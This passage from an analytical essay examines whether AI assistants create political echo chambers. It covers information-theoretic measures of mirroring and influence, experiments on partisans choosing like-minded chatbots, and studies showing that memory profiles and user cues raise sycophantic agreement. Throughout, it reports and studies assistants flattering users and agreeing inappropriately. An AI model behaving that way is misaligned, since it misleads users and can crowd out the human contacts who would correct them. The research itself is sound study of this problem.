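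Chen and colleagues did not match the random messages by topic, and their results suggest that this affected the size of the gap. On the users' side, the gap was 0.055 for conversations about coding but only 0.018 for those that fit none of the study's topic categories. The researchers attribute the larger gap to the shared topic.

Ignoring topic would be a worse mistake with opinions. An assistant might take a left-wing position on climate and a right-wing position on policing, whoever asks. If left-wing users mostly ask about climate and right-wing users mostly ask about policing, its replies will usually match the user's politics. Swapping replies across topics would then make the assistant appear to adapt its positions to the user, while swapping them within each topic would show that it doesn't.

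The result also depends on whether replies are swapped between assistants or only among users of the same one. If users have sorted themselves between two assistants with fixed and opposite views, actual coherence is 1. Swapping replies across both assistants gives 0.568, as with the perfect mirror. Swapping only among users of the same assistant leaves coherence at 1, which shows that neither assistant adjusts to its users. Comparing the two swaps can therefore distinguish mirroring from a match between users and assistants, but it can't show whether those users chose a like-minded assistant or came to agree with it.

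Even a careful swap doesn't separate what users believe from what they ask for. Someone who wants to scrap the bus lanes may ask for their drawbacks, and a supporter may ask for their benefits. An assistant that does what each user asks will give each a reply that matches their view, even if it would have given both the same answer to the same question.

### Splitting mutual information by time

Mutual information has no direction, but conversations have a strict order that can supply one. The user writes, the assistant replies, and the user writes again. Let Uₜ be the opinion in the user's message, Aₜ the opinion in the reply, and Uₜ₊₁ the opinion in the user's next message on the topic. There are then two quantities to calculate:

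- **Mirroring** is I(Uₜ; Aₜ), or how much the user's opinion reveals about the reply.
- **Influence** is I(Aₜ; Uₜ₊₁ | Uₜ), or how much the reply reveals about the user's next opinion to someone who already knows the user's previous one.

Written out, the influence measure is

I(Aₜ; Uₜ₊₁ | Uₜ) = Σ p(uₜ, aₜ, uₜ₊₁) · ln [ p(uₜ₊₁ | uₜ, aₜ) / p(uₜ₊₁ | uₜ) ]

The vertical bar means "given". The fraction compares two predictions of the user's next opinion, one that uses the reply and one that doesn't. If the reply doesn't improve the prediction, the two are equal and the logarithm is zero.

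Measuring influence requires taking the user's previous opinion into account. If the perfect mirror's users never change their minds, I(Aₜ; Uₜ₊₁) is still 0.693, because each reply matches an opinion the user already had. In *Measuring Information Transfer*, Schreiber objects that adding a time lag to mutual information doesn't separate information that two systems exchange from information they share because of a common history. Schreiber's alternative, transfer entropy, was introduced in 2000 and compares two predictions in the way described above. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning (2025)* gives its simplest version, which uses one past value of each series and has the same form as the influence measure here.

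Schreiber measured lagged mutual information and transfer entropy between the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea. Lagged mutual information was nearly the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath over much of the range tested. Schreiber adds that heart and breath might both have been responding to some external trigger.

Suppose that users change sides a quarter of the time after an opposing reply from the 80% assistant and never after a matching one. Someone who knows only a user's previous opinion would put the chance of a change at 5%, while someone who also knows the reply would put it at either 25% or zero. The influence measure is 0.086 nats.

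Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, calculate transfer entropy from the text, so nobody has to score opinions. A language model predicts a speaker's next message with and without access to what the other speaker wrote earlier, and the transfer entropy is how much that access improves the prediction. In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, it averaged 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word) from the persuader to the other person, and 0.05 bits in the other direction.

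Transfer entropy measures whether one person's words help to predict another's, not whether they persuade. "No, bus lanes don't cause congestion" is easier to predict after someone has blamed bus lanes for congestion, but the person saying it is plainly unconvinced. A low value doesn't show that persuasion failed either. Transfer entropy was lower when persuaders told personal stories or stressed their credibility, but Goodall and colleagues say this does not mean those strategies were ineffective.

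The mirroring measure also has a weakness. If earlier replies shaped the user's opinion, Uₜ and Aₜ will match even when the assistant's views are fixed. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem with style, where a user may sound like the assistant because the user adapted or because the assistant had already done so. The first exchange is the most useful here because a new user hasn't read any replies yet. In the GPT-4o conversations, the assistant's similarity to its own user exceeded its similarity to random users by 0.171 in the first reply, about 2.5 times the later average gap.

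### Why a positive value may not be influence

Shalizi and Thomas's argument about friends also applies to the influence measure. With a chatbot, the hidden trait is anything the assistant can detect in a message but the researcher's score leaves out. Suppose 20% of users on each side have doubts. Their messages still score +1 or −1, but their wording is hesitant, so the assistant argues the other side. A quarter of the doubters later change sides, but they would have done so whatever the assistant said. The influence measure is 0.086 nats, the same as when the replies caused the changes.

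Users can also become more like an assistant for reasons unrelated to it. Chen and colleagues found that people used "I" and similar words less as their conversations with GPT-4o went on, which brought them closer to the model's style. But the same decline occurred in telephone conversations between strangers, so it probably happens in conversations generally.

The influence measure also fails to distinguish persuasion from backlash. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) construct two series of zeros and ones, X and Y. X is a sequence of coin flips, and Y's next value is 1 if exactly one of the two is currently 1, and 0 otherwise. Transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit, the maximum, although X by itself doesn't help predict Y. James and colleagues argue that this bit comes from both series together and that crediting it to X is a mistake.

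The same pattern could occur with an assistant that takes sides at random. Suppose supporters of the bus lanes adopt whatever position it takes, while opponents distrust it and adopt the reverse. The influence measure is then 0.693 nats (one bit), but half the users end up disagreeing with the reply they received. Researchers would have to check separately whether users moved toward the assistant or away from it.

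### Why logs cannot show a perfect mirror's influence

For a perfect mirror, the influence measure is always zero. The proof takes two lines:

1. Since Aₜ = Uₜ in every exchange, the reply adds nothing to what Uₜ already reveals, so p(uₜ₊₁ | uₜ, aₜ) = p(uₜ₊₁ | uₜ).
2. Every logarithm in the formula is therefore ln 1, which is 0, so I(Aₜ; Uₜ₊₁ | Uₜ) = 0.

The proof holds whatever effect the replies have on the user. The measure is zero because users with the same view always get the same reply. Every supporter of the bus lanes gets a supportive reply, so there are no supporters who got a different reply to compare them with.

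Chat logs alone can't show whether an assistant's agreement affected its users' views. Suppose an assistant perfectly mirrors its users' views, and none of them changes sides for a month. They may be stubborn people who would have kept their views whatever the assistant wrote, or perhaps 30% of them would have changed their minds if it hadn't kept agreeing with them. The logs would be the same in both cases. They also can't explain why users who start at +0.5 and −0.5 all move to +0.8 and −0.8 respectively, since either the assistant's agreement or a bitter local election could have caused the shift.

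This is a known problem with conditional mutual information. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, note that if one variable is a copy of another, the measure is zero even when the copy strongly influences a third variable. They also note that observational data can't show how a system would respond to combinations of causes that never occur. If a chatbot mirrors its user perfectly, the user and the reply never disagree, so the data can't show what would happen if they did.

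Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, give an example that applies directly to a chatbot. Two variables, X and Y, always have the same value, and a third, Z, depends on them. Let X be the assistant's reply, Y the user's current view and Z the user's next view. In one version, Z copies X, so the user believes whatever the assistant writes. In another, Z copies X if X and Y agree and is otherwise random, so an opposing reply would leave the user equally likely to take either side.

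Because X and Y never differ, both versions produce identical data, and the conditional measure is zero in both. Ay and Polani then calculate what would happen if someone set X and Y independently. The effect of X on Z would be 1 bit in the first version and about 0.31 bits in the second. A third version, in which the user ignores the assistant and keeps their current view, would also produce the same data, but the effect would be zero.

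Schreiber describes a similar case, a simulation in which neighboring points in a chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Mutual information between them was one bit and transfer entropy was zero, which Schreiber calls the desired result because the points were not exchanging information. Ay and Polani show that such a zero can also be wrong. In another of their examples, two nodes alternate between 0 and 1 and are always opposite each other. Each may be copying the other's last value or reversing its own. Transfer entropy is zero in both cases, although when the nodes copy, each completely determines the other's next value.

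The problem arises even when the assistant sometimes disagrees with users. Suppose again that a quarter of users who receive an opposing reply change sides and nobody else does. The influence measure is 0.086 nats if the assistant agrees with users 80% of the time, 0.012 if it agrees 99% of the time, and zero if it always agrees. An opposing reply would have the same effect on its reader in all three cases. A company that made its assistant more sycophantic could therefore appear to have reduced the assistant's influence on users.

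Every assistant in the table except the 80% one gives the same reply to everyone on a given side, so the influence measure would be zero for all of them, not just for the ones that mirror the user.

The economist Charles Manski calls a closely related difficulty the reflection problem. Manski (2006) explains in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* that someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together can't tell from the movements alone whether the image causes the person's movements, the image reflects them, or both respond to something else. Watching more people and mirrors doesn't help, because the observer needs to know something about optics and human behavior.

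*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991), which is mainly about how groups affect their members, gives an example in which the conclusion depends on an assumption that the data can't test. A researcher has data on students' ability, ethnicity and achievement. The data can be consistent with students matching the achievement of peers who share their ability and ethnicity. But if the researcher defines peers by ethnicity alone and assumes that ability and ethnicity both affect achievement directly, the same data can be consistent with peers having no effect.

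A company can record everything its assistant receives before it writes a reply, whereas researchers can rarely record everything that affects who befriends whom. Assistants also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different replies. Researchers could rerun the assistant many times on a recorded conversation to estimate how likely each reply was, then compare similar users who got different replies by chance. This would not work for an assistant that perfectly mirrors the user's view, because chance would never produce a reply that departs from that view.

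Researchers can rerun the assistant with a different user's opinion attached to see how its replies depend on that opinion, which is the optics in Manski's mirror analogy, but they can't rerun the user. If an assistant perfectly mirrors its users' opinions, logs alone therefore can't identify its influence on them, however many conversations the logs contain. To measure that influence, researchers have to give some users replies that such an assistant would never have written.

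## Whether people choose assistants that share their views

Selection is easier to observe than influence because researchers can offer people several assistants and record which one each person picks before any assistant can adapt to its user. Selection covers both choosing one assistant over another, perhaps because of its politics, and taking conversations to an assistant that people would otherwise have had with a friend or relative.

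### Choosing among assistants

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct evidence, an experiment by Michael Heseltine and four colleagues. In the experiment, 1,884 people in the United States evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use in a task that paid them for accuracy. The researchers randomly showed participants either the systems' brand names or neutral labels. Some participants started with political questions and others with general knowledge.

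Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, from Anthropic. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later, paid task. Törnberg and colleagues interpret these gaps using a simplified market with two assistants, one suited to each party. In that market, the first gap would mean that 55% of partisans choose the assistant suited to their party, and the second that 60% do. Politics affected the choice, but many people still chose the other side's assistant.

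If partisans chose an assistant for the pleasure of hearing their own views, paying them for accuracy should have narrowed the gap. It didn't, perhaps because people believe that an assistant on their side gets more answers right, so payment gives them no reason to switch. The gap was larger in the paid task, but that task also came later in the experiment, so the result doesn't show that payment increases sorting.

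When participants chose again, 71% returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four. Törnberg and colleagues give separate loyalty parameters for the two labeling conditions, which imply return rates of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names. This loyalty matters because one early choice could determine what someone hears for months. But people may return to an assistant because its answers are clear or because they like the brand, so a high return rate isn't in itself evidence of political selection.

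It is also unclear whether participants chose assistants for their answers or for their makers' reputations. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the slant of answers from many models. In the first results, reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), people perceived OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning and xAI's as the second most. Among models released by late summer, people perceived xAI's Grok as the most left-leaning, according to Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*. A Republican who chose Grok for its politics at that time was probably relying on Musk's reputation, since even Republicans perceived Grok's answers as left-leaning.

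Grok may have come to fit its reputation since then. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that seven chatbots tested on political quizzes had changed little in response to Washington's shifting politics, with Grok the one noticeable exception. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models to name the candidate to vote for in almost 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* ("Grok chooses Republicans and OpenAI chooses Democrats"). Convovo reached the models through the interface for software developers and told them not to hedge. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, so ordinary users see a much smaller difference. However, Convovo's head, Tapan Parikh, later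 got similar recommendations from the apps with simple prompts.

Heseltine's experiment could help separate the effect of an assistant's reputation from the effect of its content. Some participants saw only neutral labels, so brand names can't explain a partisan gap among them. But Törnberg and colleagues don't report the gap separately for that group.

People also sort themselves between assistants outside experiments. On the social network X, users can tag Grok or a rival assistant, Perplexity, under a post and ask whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) analyzed 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. Because users could tag either bot on the same platform, unequal access explains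 less of this difference than it would with two separate apps.

Even so, a Democrat who tags Perplexity may be avoiding a Musk product rather than choosing a bot they think shares their views. The choice did affect what people read. When both bots rated the same post, Renault and colleagues found that they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. Those figures don't show whether each bot's verdicts favored the party of the people who used it.

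### Comparing choices with a baseline

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…*, gave 293 American adults a choice between two fact-checking chatbots built on the same OpenAI model. One searched left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other was its right-leaning equivalent. The menu listed example outlets for each bot, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but didn't call either bot liberal or conservative. Participants then used their chosen bot to check eight political headlines.

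Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right bot. But 75.4% of moderates also chose the left bot, so it must have had some appeal beyond partisanship. Perhaps people considered its outlets more reputable or had heard of more of them. The gap between liberals and conservatives therefore doesn't by itself show that liberals are keener on a like-minded assistant.

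Studies of friendship have the same problem with baseline homophily, and an index that the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1958 corrects for it:

Index = (H − w) / (1 − w)

H is the share of group members' contacts who also belong to the group, and w is the group's share of the population, which H would equal if people mixed at random. The numerator, H − w, is the excess over chance, and the denominator, 1 − w, is the largest possible excess. The index is 0 if people mix at random, 1 if they have no contacts outside their group, and negative if they favor outsiders. If a group makes up 30% of a town and 65% of its members' friends are also members, the index is 0.35 / 0.70, or 0.5.

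Applying the index to the fact-checking study requires an adaptation, because there are only two bots and neither makes up a share of a population. One option is to use the moderates' choices as w, on the assumption that they show how people choose when neither bot is on their side. The baseline is then 0.754 for choosing the left bot and 0.246 for choosing the right one:

- **Liberals:** (0.888 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.54
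- **Conservatives:** (0.642 − 0.246) / (1 − 0.246) = 0.53

By this measure, the two groups preferred a like-minded bot almost equally, although the raw shares differ by almost 25 points. The result is consistent with a little over half of each group always choosing their own side's bot and the rest choosing as moderates did.

The near-tie depends heavily on the baseline, as the table shows.

| Share who would pick the left bot if partisanship played no part | Index for liberals | Index for conservatives |
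|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 75.4% (the moderates' choices) | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Moderates were only part of a sample of 293, so their figure could easily be five points off. They may also have had political reasons for avoiding Breitbart, in which case the true baseline is lower and liberals were the more selective group. Both groups still score well above zero in every row, so the study is good evidence that liberals and conservatives each favored their own side's bot, but it doesn't reliably show which group did so more.

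The preference in He and colleagues' fact-checking study was also much stronger than in Heseltine's experiment. In the simplified market with two assistants, w is 0.5 and Coleman's index equals the gap between the parties, so its values are 0.10 and 0.20. The studies probably differ because He and colleagues' participants knew little about the bots except which news outlets they used, and were about to do a political task. Heseltine's participants had seen the systems' answers and could choose on quality or style. Real users also consider price, convenience and what their employer pays for, so politics probably affects their choice less than it did in the fact-checking study.

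Choosing a like-minded bot didn't lead to like-minded answers, either. The left bot gave the correct verdict on at least 88% of both true and false headlines, and the right bot on at least 80%, so they must have agreed on most of them. This was partly because He and colleagues had instructed both to cite independent fact-checkers where possible. A conservative who chose the like-minded bot was still usually told that a false story flattering to conservatives was false. In a companion study, 412 people used both bots in turn, and their trust in a headline generally followed the verdict whichever bot delivered it. Whether the bot shared the user's politics made a modest difference for true headlines that didn't suit those politics, and no detectable difference for false ones.

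### How much choice people have

So far, few people use the assistants that divide Americans by party. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about half of US adults said they used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, or close to nine in ten chatbot users, while only 8% used Grok and 6% used Claude. Even if every Grok user were a Republican and every Claude user a Democrat, those two products could separate at most 14% of adults by party, and many of those people probably use ChatGPT as well.

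Where nearly everyone has the same assistant, choice doesn't explain why its views match a user's. The match may instead be induced homophily, which is similarity that people don't choose. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters saw nearly all the major models as left-leaning. If the raters are right, a Democrat can get a like-minded assistant without looking for one, but a Republican has to search, so a Republican's like-minded assistant is better evidence of selection.

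People may get a wider range of political views to choose from in assistants. Brookings tested two overtly political chatbots alongside five mainstream ones, and notes that new models on conservative social media sites are dividing the market, though they perform unevenly. Hall told Harrison that offering models with different political views might be a good idea, because no single company would then dictate values to everyone. But Hall also worried that people might choose an AI for its values and then hear only what they already believe.

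Selection also matters less if people rarely discuss politics with an assistant. In the February survey, 13% of adults said they got news from chatbots. In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% used them for election information. Hall cites a higher estimate from a survey conducted with co-authors, that one in five Americans were already asking ChatGPT about politics. The figures may be compatible, since someone can ask about tariffs or abortion without considering it news or election information. By any of these estimates, most adults don't consult an assistant about politics.

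### Whether people want neutral answers

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that people don't prefer answers slanted toward their own views. We would expect that preference if people sought out like-minded assistants to hear their own views. The team put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans judged the answers. People compared anonymized answers head to head, so they couldn't be reacting to a brand (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

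Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other party and independents did. But all three groups rated answers they saw as unslanted much higher than slanted ones. Hall concludes that, at least in this study, Americans on the whole want neutral answers to contentious questions more than they want an assistant that echoes them.

Readers tend to find their own views neutral, which complicates this conclusion. When asked whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, an Alibaba model answered that it should, because abolition promotes fairness and human life is always valuable. Someone who already opposes the death penalty might call that answer balanced and rate it highly, which would appear in the results as a preference for neutrality. The ratings show some sign of this, since Democrats saw less left-wing slant than Republicans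 did in the same answers.

Bias of that kind can't easily explain another of the team's results. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, people found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them and to say they would consider using the model. For example, a Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. The answers changed while the readers' politics stayed the same. This is the best evidence available that many people value balance when they see it.

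This evidence is still only about isolated answers. The raters judged replies to questions the researchers had written, and the models had no information about the raters' opinions. In a real conversation, the user may have just explained why the death penalty is wrong, and a balanced reply may then feel like a rebuff. Hall recognizes that personal chatbots may be different. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, in the same newsletter, cites research suggesting that people would rather use a chatbot tailored to their own politics, although they come away knowing less.

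The preference for neutral answers is also compatible with the partisan choices in the other two experiments. A conservative may want an unbiased fact-check and pick the bot that draws on Fox News because they trust Fox News to be less biased than The Guardian. They will end up with a like-minded assistant even though they weren't looking for agreement. This counts as homophily under network measures and under any definition based on whom people actually talk to. The motive does affect what might change the behavior, because evidence of the bot's errors could lead this person to switch but might not matter to someone who uses it for reassurance.

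### Liking agreement and choosing a like-minded contact

People seem to choose agreement in personal matters. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 adults described a situation they wanted advice on and discussed it briefly with three versions of an assistant. The sycophantic version agreed with and supported the user's views, the neutral version gave several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version questioned the user's reasoning. Participants used the three versions in random order, labelled only as Models A, B and C.

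When participants chose the version they most wanted to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were more likely than people who picked another version to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Many people who chose the sycophantic version therefore seem to have known that they were giving something up, or at least not to have chosen it for the quality of its advice.

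However, people can prefer an assistant that agrees with them without choosing one that already shares their views. With friends the two usually go together, because friends have their own opinions and agree when those match. The sycophantic assistant had no position on anyone's dilemma until the participant supplied one. If a Democrat and a Republican both prefer such an assistant, they will choose the same product, and Coleman's index for the two parties will be zero. Yet each will hear their own side in every conversation, because the assistant mirrors whoever is using it.

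A like-minded assistant can still disagree with its user. If a Republican supports abortion rights, a consistently conservative assistant would share most of their politics but argue with them about abortion, while a sycophantic one would agree with them about everything. Choosing between the two would show whether this person prefers a like-minded contact or agreement. None of these experiments offered that choice. Heseltine's participants chose among existing products, He and colleagues' participants chose between two fixed slants, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose among three conversational styles. High ratings for agreeable replies are even weaker evidence that people choose like-minded assistants, because someone who rates a reply hasn't chosen which assistant to talk to.

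Where to look for an echo chamber depends on whether people mainly want an assistant that shares their politics or one that agrees with whatever they say. If they want shared politics, people with different views will gradually move to different assistants, and sales figures and surveys of who uses which assistant should show this. Feedback from those separate audiences might then push the assistants further apart. If they want agreement, one sycophantic assistant can satisfy everyone, and the separation will be visible only in the conversations. Most chatbot users have ChatGPT, so the second possibility deserves at least as much attention as the first.

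### Choosing an assistant over other people

An assistant can also make someone's contacts more like-minded by replacing people who disagree with them. Suppose a woman normally has ten conversations about politics a week, five with people who share her views and five with people who don't. If she adds five conversations with an agreeable assistant, the share in which she hears agreement rises from 50% to 67%. If those five replace her conversations with people who disagree, the share rises to 100%. The assistant behaves the same way in both cases, but only the second makes her segregated in the sense that Kataoka and colleagues require. It also removes the people most likely to notice if the assistant misleads her.

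The best evidence on whether this happens is a three-week experiment, also by Ibrahim and colleagues. They recruited 1,400 American adults, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analyzed data from 1,364. Three groups each talked to a different version of OpenAI's GPT-4o (sycophantic, neutral or challenging), and a fourth group used no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 sessions, four a week, on personal topics such as relationships, careers and habits. The researchers wrote the topics around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm. The assistant kept no memory between sessions.

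Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to the assistant and how inclined they were to take it to close friends and family. People still favored friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would lean further toward the assistant than one from the neutral group about 55% of the time. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It seemed to come mainly from people feeling better understood by the assistant, not from greater certainty about their decisions.

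The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 0.20. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed this outcome in advance only as exploratory, so it needs replication. They suggest that people were comparing their friends with the assistant. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups. The team also tested whether the assistant had turned users against other people by taking the user's side in quarrels. A separate study of 1,099 people found no increase in how much users blamed the other person after one conversation.

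However, participants did not spend less time with other people. The effect size for social time was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. After three weeks, people valued the assistant more and their friends' company slightly less. This suggests that sycophancy changes how people feel about their other contacts before it changes how many they have, if it affects the number at all.

The experiment may understate the effect. Three weeks is a short time for a friendship to end, and a commercial assistant that remembers its user might be harder to give up than one that starts afresh each session. The experiment may also overstate the effect, because the researchers paid people to hold a fixed number of conversations on topics chosen to bring out sycophancy, which few people would do unprompted. The main comparison was with a neutral assistant, so these effects are due to agreement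 rather than to chatbot use in general.

One of the team's shorter studies suggests how people might come to see less of others. The 592 participants each named someone they would normally go to for advice on a problem, then discussed the problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Those who had the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (effect size 0.26) and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (effect size 0.18). Both effects were somewhat larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. Someone who feels this way might well not talk to a friend or relative who would have disagreed with them. But the study asked only about expectations immediately after the chat, and didn't follow up to see whether participants talked to the person they had named.

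Americans report little change so far. In the February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support and fewer used them for companionship. When asked about relationships, respondents most often said that chatbots neither helped nor hurt. But people may not notice gradual changes in their own habits, and a sample like this includes few heavy users, so the survey can't rule out that heavy users have less contact with other people.

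Neither the survey nor the experiment measured which contacts people might lose. For an echo chamber, losing conversations with opponents matters much more than losing conversations with allies, and people's use of assistants for personal advice may not predict either loss well. For example, someone who now takes their marriage troubles to an assistant may still argue about taxes with their brother-in-law.

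## Whether assistants move toward the user's views

If supporters and opponents of gun control both hear their own side from ChatGPT, it is probably mirroring their views, since both groups chose the same assistant. In 2026, researchers tested for mirroring with real chat histories, invented user profiles and scripted conversations, and generally found some. However, an analysis in the Financial Times found that chatbots' answers draw people with strong views toward the political center. Both findings can be true of the same answers, because an answer can lean toward a user's view and still be more moderate than that view.

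### From a remark to a different answer

Mirroring can happen in four steps. For example, a user might ask for help with a letter in March and mention that the new gun laws insult responsible owners. The assistant infers that the user is conservative, and its memory feature saves a note. In June the user asks whether the city should hire more police, and the assistant opens its answer with the arguments a conservative would make.

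An assistant can adapt to a user's political views only if it can infer them, and many people never reveal them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 38 American students used a chatbot for their usual requests for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. Two models then guessed each student's politics from these conversations, and the students rated the guesses. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. The models declined to guess politics far more often than personality, probably because everyday requests reveal less about politics.

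Assistants can infer a user's ideology more easily when the user states opinions. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) scripted conversations in which users made four statements about a topic such as abortion and later asked the assistant to place them on an ideological scale. All six systems distinguished conservative users from liberal ones. But an assistant that correctly infers a user's general ideology can still be wrong about their view on a particular issue, since some opponents of abortion favor gun control. When the users in the abortion conversations then asked about guns, which they hadn't mentioned, only Grok's answers varied with their position on abortion.

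An assistant's memory feature may fail to save the remark or to retrieve it when it becomes relevant. Outside researchers can't easily check this in commercial products, because companies don't offer their memory features through their APIs. Even an assistant that has the information may not use it if its developer has trained it to give everyone the same answer or no answer.

### Agreement without knowledge of the user

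An assistant can also become more agreeable without inferring anything. The student study tested this with ten dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from posters whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and a reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

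With no information about the user, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and 36% of Claude Sonnet 4's were sycophantic. A linear regression estimated that adding a memory profile, a summary of what a student's chats revealed, raised Gemini's rate by 45 percentage points, to roughly 75%, and Claude's by 33 points. GPT 4.1 Mini's rate started at 73% and rose by 16 points. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models tested, showed no significant change.

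The summaries had a much larger effect on these models than the chats they came from. Full chat histories raised the rate by 12 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 2 for Claude. The researchers suggest the difference may come from the instruction to personalize the reply, which accompanied the summaries but not the chats. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. Even unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

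Much of this increase may therefore come from the model becoming more lenient with everyone, rather than mirroring a particular user. Nearly everyone who describes a quarrel and asks "Was I wrong?" hopes to hear "no", so both kinds of model would look the same. To tell them apart, researchers need users who want to hear different answers.

In the study's political test, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, once with a student's chat history and once without. Students rated on a four-point scale how close each answer was to their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference to the ratings. But the better a model had guessed a student's politics, the closer its answers with the history came to that student's views. Claude's answers were rated about 0.4 points closer when its guess was very accurate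 than when it made no guess, and GPT 4.1 Mini's were rated 0.24 points closer.

Mirroring would produce that pattern, but the evidence is thin. The researchers didn't control which students revealed their politics, and those who did may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how readily they notice a slant. Even without any history, GPT 4.1 Mini's answers averaged 3.22 on a scale where 3 means "somewhat similar to my political views", so they had little room to move closer.

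### Separating warranted from inappropriate agreement

In a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning replies that failed to challenge a claim needing correction. To distinguish this from warranted agreement, they labeled the claims in 3,298 test messages before any model replied. The automated grader matched the majority label from three of the researchers on 92% of 299 replies.

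The team gave each test message to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the imaginary user who sent it. A matching profile placed directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

A profile of someone else made little difference, so the mere presence of a profile does not explain the increase. This is better evidence than the advice test that assistants adapt to the user. Still, part of the effect of personal context does not depend on the details being the user's own. A long conversation containing personal details raised inappropriate agreement by about two points even when it came from a different imaginary user, while an equally long series of math, science and coding questions lowered it by 1.45 points.

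The profile also had less effect when a conversation separated it from the message. It added 3.87 points instead of 6.97 when the math and science conversation came in between. It added only 1.82 when the conversation was from the same imaginary user, perhaps because that conversation had already revealed much of what the profile contained. An assistant that looks up a note about the user just before it answers may therefore mirror the user more than one that has the same fact far back in a long chat.

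How users expressed themselves affected agreement more than the profile did. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who signaled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, and with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. That gap of 20 percentage points is almost three times the profile's effect. An assistant with no memory of its users may therefore still agree more with someone who has firm opinions than with someone who has doubts.

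These rates don't measure how often assistants mirror people in ordinary use. The team invented the users and wrote the messages to provoke agreement, and many of the claims were about the user's own abilities or work, not politics.

### Whether human ratings reward agreement

Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, in which people compare two or more replies and pick the best. A common explanation of sycophancy is that raters prefer replies that agree with them, so models learn to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three collections of ratings. They measured how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

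In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has ratings from five countries. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable.

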